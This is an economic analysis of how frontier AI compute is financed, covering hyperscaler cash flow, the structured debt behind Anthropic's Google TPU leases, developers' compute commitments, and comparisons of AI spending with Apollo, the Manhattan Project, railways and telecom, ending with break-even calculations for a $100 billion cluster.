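### Hyperscaler cash flow

When a developer rents its computing, the cloud company buys the chips and buildings first and recovers the money through the rent. The hyperscalers used to pay for this from their operating cash flow, which is the cash a business generates before it invests. Epoch AI fitted trends to the quarterly reports of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026, and found that operating cash flow grew 23% a year while capital spending grew 70%. On those trends, combined capital spending would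 exceed combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

Oracle's capital spending had already overtaken its operating cash flow by the first half of 2026, and Amazon's was about to. Amazon's free cash flow, which is what remains of operating cash flow after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%, according to The Next Web. If the same trends continue, Alphabet would reach this point early in 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. These are simple extrapolations by Epoch AI, which did not model how much new income the data centres will bring in.

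All five companies are still profitable, because their accounts spread the cost of a data centre over its life. But they need outside money to keep raising their spending this fast. The Decoder reported that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds. A developer that rents from them therefore depends on the bond and share markets even if it never borrows.

Vanguard's figures show hyperscaler spending levelling off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Analysts have forecast much too low before, and their forecast for 2026 rose by half in six months. If they are right this time, the developers can't keep up their present growth for long, because at recent rates the compute bills of OpenAI and Anthropic would total about $1 trillion in 2028. A developer's yearly budget would reach $100 billion before hyperscaler spending limited its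 growth, but it might not reach $500 billion.

### How lenders paid for Anthropic's Google chips

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub. Other companies buy the equipment, often with loans they can get because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

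In June 2026, funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, together with its competitor Blackstone and several banks, committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips for Anthropic. This is the largest deal of this kind with public details, and Apollo (2026) called it "the largest private financing ever executed". Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the deal works.

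The deal starts when Anthropic agrees to lease the racks of chips for five years, which gives the lenders a fixed schedule of payments to lend against.

A special-purpose company, which exists only for this kind of transaction, then borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic. The rent covers the interest and gradually repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks. Keeping the lease, the racks and the debt in one company makes clear what each lender can claim and who gets paid first.

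The lenders pay in about 16 instalments as the racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. Epoch AI expects the lenders to have paid out roughly $24 billion by summer 2027.

The debt has three parts, called tranches, each with its own interest rate and its own place in the queue for repayment.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
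|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Broadcom, which profits from selling the TPUs, guarantees the first two tranches. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or find a buyer for the racks. The proceeds of a sale go to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom pays whatever they are still owed, reportedly up to $29 billion.

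Lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more for tranche B than for A2. They charge part of that difference because B is repaid last, so the guarantee lowers A2's interest rate by at most 2.75 points. On A2's $24 billion, that saves at most $660 million a year.

Anthropic's rent is not public, but the terms allow a rough estimate. If equal yearly payments repaid the whole debt in five years at an average interest rate of 6%, they would come to about $8.2 billion a year, or 12% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

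Five more companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres to house the chips for the same programme, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a data centre operator, rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's support, lenders charge 7.75% on the $3.2 billion borrowed for one site, Lake Mariner. Epoch AI thinks the rate may reflect the risk of construction delays and the limits on that support.

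The two sets of loans total nearly $50 billion. Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders arranged much of the money before its revenue rose sharply. Two packages of this size would pay for a $100 billion cluster. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute, and the evidence supports that for a single cluster.

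The first deal is weaker evidence that the companies can finance what they want to do next. Broadcom (2026) announced that the same arrangement should finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028 for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost about $690 billion. That is nearly 30% of the $2.3 trillion that Apollo and Blackstone manage in total, so the plan would need many more lenders. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of the debt, its maximum exposure would approach $580 billion, less whatever the developers had repaid by then.

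### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

The losses depend mainly on how much the racks are worth when Anthropic defaults. The table assumes that the default comes at the worst moment, when the special-purpose company has borrowed the full $34.5 billion and repaid none of it, and that Broadcom chooses to have the racks sold.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
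|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The A1 and A2 lenders are safe unless the racks are almost worthless or Broadcom itself can't pay. In effect they have lent to Broadcom. Only the B lenders took much risk on Anthropic, and they put up 13% of the money.

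The debt shrinks as Anthropic pays rent, but the chips probably lose value faster. With equal payments over five years, the special-purpose company would still owe about $22 billion after two years. If a dollar keeps buying 49% more chip performance each year, racks that cost $34.5 billion would by then be worth about $15.5 billion. If Anthropic defaulted then, Broadcom and the B lenders would have to absorb the gap of more than $6 billion. A chip shortage would narrow the gap, but Anthropic is most likely to default in a slump, when other developers are cutting back and few buyers want a gigawatt of used TPUs. Broadcom would then have to pay out on its guarantee while its own sales were falling.

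Some of the companies that supply Anthropic's buildings and electricity are more exposed than the chip lenders. Lenders can move racks to another customer, but a gas plant that serves a single campus cannot be moved. Some power and data centre agreements also run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases. One of them appears to be a lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists that lease among the deals that other companies have disclosed.

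### What could cut off the money

Buying compute at short notice helped turn Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 into a loss of $567 million in the third. In its filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations and $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. The short-term compute made up about half of its compute bill for the quarter and "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. If it had cost 12% less, Anthropic would not have made an operating loss.

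Multi-year contracts avoid those prices, but they fix the bill long before the revenue is certain. Anthropic arranges its compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and some contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Most of its customers pay by use and can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future payments, less than a sixth of what Anthropic has to pay its suppliers in the year from October. The company now offers lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

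Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic case, near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. The published figures allow a rough test of that margin. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of about $68 billion a year, and its cash costs other than compute stayed at about $22 billion a year, it would take in $288 billion and pay out $545 billion by the end of 2030. It could cover the $257 billion shortfall with the $264 billion it has available, but it would enter 2031 with about $7 billion left and $449 billion of commitments still to pay.

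It could cancel some agreements before then. SpaceX, which owns xAI, disclosed that the May 2026 agreement for the Colossus sites runs until May 2029, but that either company could end it with 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic has since signed further deals with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion in all (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The notice period in the May agreement protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also lets SpaceX take the chips back when they are scarce.

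Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million between the two quarters. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, growing slightly faster than the company's compute spending has been.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI maintains that it is growing rapidly. If its revenue stayed at $50 billion while its compute bill tripled to $150 billion in 2027, it would need at least $100 billion from investors or lenders that year. The $122 billion it raised in March would cover the gap for little more than a year, even if it had spent none of the money in 2026. OpenAI would have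 to slow its spending growth unless investors expected the spending to earn a good return.

Suppliers that finance their own customers create a further danger. In November, seven companies that make chips or memory or rent out computing bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic's shares: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Forlini lists up to $42 billion of financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Much of this money returns to the suppliers as orders, which raise their sales and share prices and make it easier for them to finance the next round. If demand for AI fell short, the suppliers would lose sales, the value of their shares in Anthropic and the money they had guaranteed, all at once.

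Suppliers provided only 22% of what Anthropic raised in November, so its share sales could probably continue without them. Suppliers' guarantees would be harder to replace. Lenders provided only $4.5 billion of the chip debt without a guarantee, and they charged 8.5% interest on it.

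## How the sum compares with past industrial projects

Investors and governments have paid for construction on this scale before. Spending $100 billion in one year would take about 0.32% of US GDP in 2026, slightly less than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme took in its most expensive year. The AI build-out as a whole is much larger. The five biggest hyperscalers plan to invest about 2.4% of US GDP in 2026, twice the share that telecom companies invested at the peak of their boom in 2000.

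### Why published comparisons disagree

Published figures for the cost of Apollo differ by a factor of about three. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives $98 billion in 2008 dollars, while the Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Some of the difference is overhead for ground facilities and salaries, which makes up $5.2 billion of the Society's $25.8 billion total before adjusting for inflation. General prices also rose by 40% to 50% between 2008 and 2025. Most of the rest arises because the Society adjusts for inflation with NASA's own index for aerospace projects, which has risen faster than general prices.

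Neither figure accounts for the growth of the economy. A spreadsheet by Casey Dreier, who compiled the Society's data, puts the whole lunar effort, including the Gemini flights and robotic probes, at $326 billion after inflation. The same share of the economy would have been $717 billion in 2020 and would be roughly $1 trillion in 2026. So $100 billion is about the same as Apollo's cost in 2008 dollars, about a third of the cost in more recent dollars, and about a tenth of it when measured as a share of the economy.

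The projects also rank differently by total cost than by peak-year share of GDP. The Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five years, less than a quarter of what Apollo cost over fourteen, but each took about 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. At today's prices, $100 billion would pay for about three Manhattan Projects, though as a share of GDP it is less than either project took in its peak year.

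Writers also confuse Apollo's budget with NASA's. In 1966 Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion. Berg and Ho put NASA's budget at about 0.8% of GDP, while the Congressional Research Service's figures imply 0.6%. The two sources may have used different measures of the budget, such as cash spent and new funding.

### One scale for all the projects

The table shows each project's spending in its peak year as a share of US GDP, and what that share would be worth in the 2026 economy of about $31.5 trillion. The averages come from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, and from an earlier draft.

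| Project | Peak-year share | Average share | Peak share of 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion in one year | 0.32% | | $100 billion |
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | | $130 billion |
| Apollo alone (1966) | 0.4% | | $130 billion |
| NASA as a whole (1966) | 0.6% to 0.8% | | $190 billion to $250 billion |
| Electrification (1905–1925) | | 1.1% | |
| Telecom (peak 2000) | 1.2% | 1.1% | $380 billion |
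| Highways (peak 1964) | 2.0% | 1.6% | $630 billion |
| Railways (peak 1870) | 6.0% | 2.2% | $1.9 trillion |
| Housing (peak 2005) | 6.6% | | $2.1 trillion |
| Five hyperscalers (2026) | 2.4% so far | | $755 billion |

Manhattan and Apollo were single projects, so they are the right comparison for one developer's $100 billion. The rows from electrification down cover whole sectors and should be compared with the AI build-out as a whole.

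The railway peak is the least certain number. It comes from *Just how much are we spending on AI?* by the venture capitalist Tunguz (2025), which ranks projects by their most expensive year. Economists have also had to reconstruct the GDP of 1870. Most other estimates are lower. *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, by the historian Ahamed (2026), gives 2% to 3% of GDP for the boom of the 1870s. Van Nieuwerburgh's average for 1870 to 1890 is 2.2%. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* reports that he said in an interview this may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. He also warned that his historical figures use different bases.

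Some people also claim that railway spending reached 20% of GDP. A forum commenter called tripletao looked for the source and instead found an economics working paper that put average spending at 2.5% to 2.9% of GDP for the decades from the 1830s to the 1850s. At 2.2% a year, nine years of railway investment add up to 20% of one year's GDP, so somebody may have mistaken a total for several years for an annual figure.

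The highway figures are too high for the interstates alone. An average of 1.6% of GDP from 1956 to 1973 comes to more than $200 billion in nominal dollars, but the official 1991 cost estimate for the entire interstate system was about $129 billion. The percentages probably include spending on other roads.

*Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (World Bank *World Development Report* team, 2026) reports that listed telecom companies' capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. The 2000 total was 1.2% of GDP, which matches the peak in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026), also the source of the housing figure. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives about 1.5%, perhaps because it counts more companies. Lists of "telecom" companies vary a good deal: one by the investment firm Apollo (2026)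 includes equipment makers such as Cisco and Nokia.

### How large the AI build-out is

Estimates for AI differ even more, mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Period | Share of US GDP | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz | Early 2026 | 0.8% | US data centres, servers and networks, above the earlier trend |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 1% | US data centres and chip factories |
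| Wachter and Wachter | 2025 | 1.2% | Worldwide investment by five hyperscalers |
| Slok | 2025 | 1.4% | Hyperscaler investment |
| Wachter and Wachter | 2026 | 2.4% | Worldwide investment by five hyperscalers |
| Apricitas | Early 2026 | 3.5% | US data centres, computers and all software |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 2025–2032 | 3.6% | Scenario for US data centres and their power supply |

The economics newsletter Apricitas (2026) gets to 3.5% of GDP by including more than $750 billion a year of software, much of which has little to do with AI. Without software, its figures come to about 1%. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, subtracts the spending on computers that would have happened anyway and gets a slightly lower figure.

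The hyperscaler figures are higher because they include warehouses, offices and foreign data centres. Epoch AI assumes about 70% of hyperscalers' capital spending is in the United States, which would reduce the 2.4% for 2026 to 1.7%. The estimates for 2025 differ partly because Wachter and Wachter use Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years, which end in the middle of the calendar year. Forecasts for 2026 also rose during the year. In February, Apollo expected spending of only about 2% of GDP.

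Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.6% comes from a scenario in which the United States completes 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 and has begun spending on another 118 gigawatts to be finished later. Investment in both totals $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. If the shares were about 1.3% in 2025 and 2.4% in 2026, the remaining six years would have to average over 4%. According to Slok, analysts expect hyperscaler investment of only about 3% a year from 2027 to 2029. Van Nieuwerburgh concludes that the build-out would exceed the railways' average share, but it has not done so yet.

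The comparison also changes when booms are measured by how much investment rose. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), found that the rise in AI investment was about the size of the US shale boom and half that of the dot-com boom. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom were more than five times as large relative to GDP. Its AI data end in 2025, so the gap has since narrowed.

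A $100 billion cluster is about 13% of what the five hyperscalers plan to invest in 2026. A single training run with an amortised cost of $100 billion would need a much larger cluster, costing $1.5 trillion. Building it in one year would cost 4.8% of GDP, more than anything in the table except railways and housing at their peaks.

### The proposal for a national AI project

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop general AI. In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated what such a project could build. They assumed that the government would start it, private companies would pool their chips, and spending would match the peak share of GDP spent on either the Manhattan Project (0.4%, or $122 billion a year) or NASA (0.8%, or $244 billion a year). They took money and political support for granted and looked mainly for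 physical limits.

One estimate is based on spending $244 billion a year for three years, with price-performance improving 30% a year. The project would buy almost four times as much computing speed as the first year's money alone (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²). A 100-day run on all this hardware would perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The other estimate is based on Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho calculated that AI hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion after depreciation, and that companies would add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027 the country would have 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The same chips would perform only 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP with the utilisation and number format used in the first estimate.

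Their main result is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which falls between the two estimates. This is about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4 and 400 times that used for Grok 4, and it would put the United States about two years ahead of the existing trend. It would cost $732 billion over three years. With $100 billion a year, the first method gives about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Berg and Ho calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. They thought the government could supply it from 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants already planned for 2027, at a cost of about $8 billion. The government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first, to get equipment sooner. It could also enlarge planned sites in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, and take over power from nearby plants.

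The power estimate looks too low. The 27 million H100-equivalents would draw about 12 gigawatts at the power per H100-equivalent implied by the Foxconn chairman's figures for Nvidia's Rubin racks, and about 16 gigawatts at the level projected for Microsoft's Wisconsin site. Berg and Ho list 40% utilisation among their inputs. If they reduced the power estimate to match, that would explain much of the gap, because a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic still draws most of its full power. At 12 gigawatts or more, the planned gas plants would not be enough, and electricity could limit the project after all.

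Berg and Ho raised other objections themselves. The government might never start a national project. A war over Taiwan might prompt one, but it could also cut off the supply of chips. The sudden increase in demand from such a project would raise prices. Larger runs also require experiments and derisking runs that take time however much money is available, and Berg and Ho thought this might partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer than planned.

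It has not started one on these terms, but private companies have spent the money anyway. The hyperscalers' spending in 2026, at 2.4% of GDP, is three times NASA's peak share by Berg and Ho's measure. If 70% of the world's AI chips are in the United States, the country will have about 37 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, well over the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected by the end of 2027.

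The chips bought with private money are spread across several companies, which use many of them to serve customers. The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the chips would by itself multiply the computing power of the largest project by four or five.

Some sites have also fallen short of their plans. Berg and Ho counted on 3.4 gigawatts of planned capacity at Abilene. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's campus there would stop at the original 1.2 gigawatts, because the companies had cancelled an expansion of nearly a gigawatt. The campus was due to be finished in March 2026, but Palladium thought it might not have full power until mid-2027. Epoch AI's figures from late November suggest it reached full power sooner.

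### Goals and customers

The Manhattan Project had one goal, a working bomb, and physicists had good reason to think it was possible. They achieved the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, the month President Roosevelt gave final approval. But nobody knew which method of making the fuel would work, so the project paid for both uranium and plutonium plants. The original estimate was $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final bill was $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much. In 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding without knowing what the project was. An AI developer with a similar overrun would have to justify it to shareholders long before the project was finished.

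Apollo's goal was just as clear. Its spending peaked three years before the first landing, so engineers had money for the hard problems early on. The government stopped paying once the landings were over.

The Congressional Research Service contrasts both projects with federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. The government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on that research over 35 years, more than it spent on either project, and the results disappointed many people. The energy programme had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its technology had to appeal to private customers. In the two projects, the government set the goal and was the only customer.

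General AI is closer to energy research in both respects, because developers disagree about what would count as success and they need private customers. Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, but not that present methods can produce it for $100 billion. Developers do have one large advantage over the bomb makers, since a model that falls short of general AI can still earn billions of dollars, while an unfinished bomb is useless.

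Taxpayers carried the whole risk of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Private investors built most of the railways, but the federal government helped the transcontinental line with land grants and long-term loans (Brookings, *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure*). An OpenAI executive suggested a government guarantee for AI infrastructure but backed away after public criticism. For now, shareholders and lenders carry most of the risk.

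### What was left after the crashes

Railway investors lost heavily. Jay Cooke's bank failed in 1873, and more than a hundred railway companies went bankrupt in a crash that began a five-year depression (Tiarsmith, 2026, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*). Telecom companies owed about $1 trillion when their boom collapsed, and 23 of them went bankrupt. They had laid so much cable that only 2.7% of the fibre was in use in 2002, according to the World Bank's team.

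Railway track and telecom cable outlasted the companies that owned them. Kshirsagar, the director of Princeton's technology policy clinic, argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that the public gained from railways, electricity and telecom even when investors lost. Farmers in Iowa paid the railway to carry their grain to Chicago but kept the profit they made by selling to a larger market. Factory owners gained by rearranging production around electric motors, while the power companies earned only the regulated price of electricity. Internet companies grew by using fibre that other companies' shareholders had paid for.

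These gains may take a long time to show up in national growth. Aldasoro and colleagues found that GDP growth fell by more than one percentage point on average after past investment booms ended, and fell most after the dot-com boom. They also found little evidence of faster growth over the next five years. But five years is a short time to judge a railway's effects, and they compared growth in those years with growth during the boom, which construction had raised.

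Kshirsagar doubts that AI will leave the public a similar benefit, because he estimates that AI chips last only one to three years. Railway track from the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, and power stations lasted 40 to 50 years.

The difference is large even if chips last four years. By Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates for a typical AI campus, $100 billion pays for about $68 billion of computing equipment, $27 billion of buildings and $5 billion of power infrastructure. If the buildings and power infrastructure last 20 years and every asset loses value at a steady rate, the campus would be worth $16 billion after ten years. A railway that cost the same and lasted 40 years would still be worth $75 billion. The same share of GDP therefore produces much less lasting value when companies spend it on AI than when they spend it on railways.

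But old chips can keep some of their value. Kshirsagar predicted that a data centre full of two-year-old H100s would have little value if a crash came in 2027. In October 2026 customers were still paying $2.74 an hour for H100s, a model then four years old, though this was during a shortage and rents would fall sharply in a crash.

After a crash, old chips would be worth running only if their computation was worth more than the electricity they used. On Berg and Ho's figures, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, which costs 18 cents an hour at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. The hardware for the same amount of computation now costs about $1.40 an hour at a site like New Carlisle, excluding electricity. If price-performance keeps improving 49% a year, that will fall to 28 cents in four years. Someone who bought used H100s for almost nothing could therefore still compete on price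 in 2030, if the chips hadn't worn out. A developer training the largest models would want newer chips, but universities and small companies could use the old ones for years.

A crash would thus leave cheap computing for several years, whereas earlier crashes left cheap transport and bandwidth for decades. The buildings and grid connections would last longer, as would the knowledge of how to train good models and any models that developers had published for others to download and run. Kshirsagar himself suggests that these open models could remain useful after a crash, as the abandoned track and cable did.

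His other concern applies even without a crash. Regulators eventually limited what railways and power companies could charge, and the owners knew little about their customers' businesses. AI companies set their own prices, can see which uses of their models are growing, and sell products that compete with their customers'. They may keep more of the gains than railway owners did, which would benefit investors but leave less for everyone else. Competition could prevent this, especially if open models stay good enough for customers to switch to.

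## Whether the expected return justifies the cost

A $100 billion cluster has to bring in about $25 billion to $30 billion a year after running costs to give its owner an 8% return. A developer growing as fast as Anthropic could add that much income within months, but a rival that matched its model could double the income needed or raise it further. Whether the spending is justified for society depends on larger and much less certain numbers. Even a small chance of general AI would be worth $100 billion if the gains came close to what some growth models predict and success was unlikely to end in disaster.

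### What the cluster has to earn

Chips lose value quickly, so the owner has to recover their price within a few years. The equal yearly payment that repays a capital cost *C* over *n* years at interest rate *r* is

*yearly payment = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))*

At 8%, the annual payment on $100 billion is $30.2 billion over four years or $25.0 billion over five. Lenders charged 7.75% to 8.5% for the riskier parts of the debt behind Anthropic's chips and data centres, so 8% is realistic for borrowed money. Shareholders usually want a higher return, and at 15% the payment rises to between $30 billion and $35 billion. But if $32 billion of the total pays for buildings and power equipment, which outlast chips, and these last 20 years, the payment at 8% falls to between $20 billion and $24 billion.

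The owner makes this payment from the revenue it has left after all other costs. The table treats the whole $100 billion as short-lived hardware.

| Share of revenue left after other costs | Revenue needed, five-year life | Revenue needed, four-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $31 billion a year | $38 billion a year |
| 60% | $42 billion a year | $50 billion a year |
| 40% | $63 billion a year | $75 billion a year |

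Anthropic's figures for the third quarter of 2026 imply that it keeps about 68% of its revenue before paying for computing. An owner would also pay up to $3.4 billion a year for electricity, at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour for 3 gigawatts. With both adjustments, the cluster needs $42 billion to $50 billion of revenue a year, and the upper figure equals OpenAI's total revenue. Anthropic's revenue is higher, but it already spends most of it on rented computing, so new sales would have to cover the cost of a new cluster. At the third quarter's growth rate of 47%, Anthropic would add enough sales in about four months.

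Using part of the cluster for research makes the target harder to reach. Less than a third of Anthropic's computing serves customers. If a third of the new cluster did so, each H100-equivalent in that third would have to bring in $7 to $8 an hour, while the rent for an H100 was $2.74 an hour in October. Customers will pay the difference only if the research produces a model they can't get more cheaply elsewhere.

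The industry as a whole is further from earning back its investment than a single cluster is. According to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), the US is investing about $840 billion a year in data centres and the equipment inside them. On the same terms, one year of building at that pace has to earn $210 billion to $254 billion a year. You and Bye cite an estimate that generative AI revenue is approaching $200 billion a year across the entire market, before costs. Some of the new data centres will serve ordinary cloud customers or sort advertisements, but most of the investment can pay off only if AI revenue keeps growing fast.

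You and Bye give reasons to expect either outcome. The growth in 2026 may be a one-off jump, after coding agents became good enough for everyday work. Something similar happened with ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year and then only threefold. But sales keep rising for some time after a product stops improving, because more people learn to use it. You and Bye think that if OpenAI and Anthropic together pass $300 billion a year in revenue by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models never improve again.

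Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has told investors its addressable market exceeds $30 trillion. The revenue the cluster needs is less than 0.2% of that. However, an addressable market is everything customers might conceivably buy from any company, so the figure is not a sales forecast.

### If a rival catches up

A developer can charge a premium for its model only while nobody else offers one as good. Apricitas warned early in 2026 that even if the technology succeeds, companies could lose heavily when their customers move to a competitor's better model.

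Suppose a rival catches up after *T* years and only a share *s* of the earnings survives. The rate at which the cluster must earn at the start is then

*starting rate = C ÷ [A(T) + s × (A(n) − A(T))]*

*A(t) = (1 − 1.08^(−t)) ÷ 0.08*

Here *A(t)* is the present value of one dollar a year for *t* years. For hardware that lasts four years, the $30 billion target rises as follows.

| Rival catches up after | Half of earnings survive | A quarter survives | Nothing survives |
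|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $47 billion a year | $66 billion a year | $108 billion a year |
| 6 months | $53 billion a year | $85 billion a year | $212 billion a year |
| 3 months | $56 billion a year | $99 billion a year | $420 billion a year |

The size of the drop in earnings matters more than when it happens. A developer that keeps half its earnings can survive a competitor matching it after three months, but one that keeps none would have to recover the full price almost immediately.

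The last column is too pessimistic for a developer that owns its chips, because it can use them to train the next model or rent them out. If all the cluster's 2.1 million H100-equivalents rented for $2.74 an hour each in the first year, and the rent then fell in line with the 49% yearly improvement in price-performance, four years of rent would have a present value of about $94 billion after electricity costs. With 80% of the chips rented, it would be $73 billion. The October rent came during a shortage, and 2.1 million extra chips would lower it. Still, the developer would probably recover a good part of its money, unless a slump in AI had cut demand for all chips. A developer that rents its computing under a long contract could not recover money this way unless it could pass the contract on.

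So far, competition has not driven prices down much. The $600 million that Anthropic lost to lower prices and discounts was less than 4% of its third-quarter revenue. But computing was scarce at the time, and price cuts are more likely once every developer has spare capacity.

### What society would gain

The developer's profit does not include most of the value a successful project creates. Customers gain whenever a model is worth more to them than its price, and competitors learn from published methods. The public can therefore benefit even if investors lose money, as happened with the railways.

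The usual argument for spending the money multiplies the value of success by its probability:

*expected gain = Δp × V − C*

The project breaks even when Δ*p* equals *C* ÷ *V*, where Δ*p* is how much the spending raises the chance of success, *C* is the cost, and *V* is the present value of success. Only the increase counts, because general AI might arrive without this project.

Estimates of *V* vary enormously. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argues in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI will raise total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and equipment do not explain, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, expects more. He predicted in an interview with 冯 (*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 2026) that US labour productivity growth would rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. The largest estimate, in *AI and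 explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), starts from the roughly $50 trillion a year that the world pays for labour, much of which AI could capture if it automated all work.

The table converts these into present values at a discount rate of 8%. The first two rows assume that the gains build up in equal steps over ten years and then last forever, and that the US economy stays at $31.5 trillion. The third row assumes that full automation starts in ten years. The last column shows the break-even point for a developer that keeps 5% of the value.

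| Estimate of the gain | Present value | Society breaks even at | Developer breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity 0.66% higher after ten years | $1.9 trillion | 5.3% | Never |
| US growth one point higher for ten years | $29 trillion | 0.35% | 7% |
| Work worth $50 trillion a year | $290 trillion | 0.03% | 0.7% |

The present values also depend on the interest rate. At 3%, which many economists would consider more suitable for gains to society, the present value in the first row is $6.1 trillion and the break-even chance falls to 1.6%.

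In Cotra's 2020 model, spending $100 billion on a training run instead of $1 billion raised the chance of transformative AI within five years by seven percentage points, which is one estimate of Δ*p*. At that estimate, the extra $99 billion would be justified if success were worth at least $1.4 trillion. However, her inputs are old, and part of the increase comes from transformative AI that might have been developed later anyway.

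Getting general AI sooner can also be valuable. If it were worth $50 trillion a year to society, bringing it forward by 18 hours would be worth $100 billion. If it were still ten years away, it would have to be brought forward by 38 hours to be worth the same amount. But $50 trillion is what AI's owners might collect, and society's gain could be much smaller. If machines took over all work and the workers produced nothing else, output would stay the same and the gain would be the workers' free time. Output grows only if the machines do more work than people did, or if people find new work.

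Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost*, reported that Altman told Stanford students he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it could find a way to pay its bills. If success is worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, his attitude follows from the formula. But the same reasoning would justify each further $100 billion for as long as it had some tiny chance of success that nobody could measure. To decide how much to spend, a developer has to know how much each further sum adds to the chance of success, and whether experiments would add more than a larger cluster.

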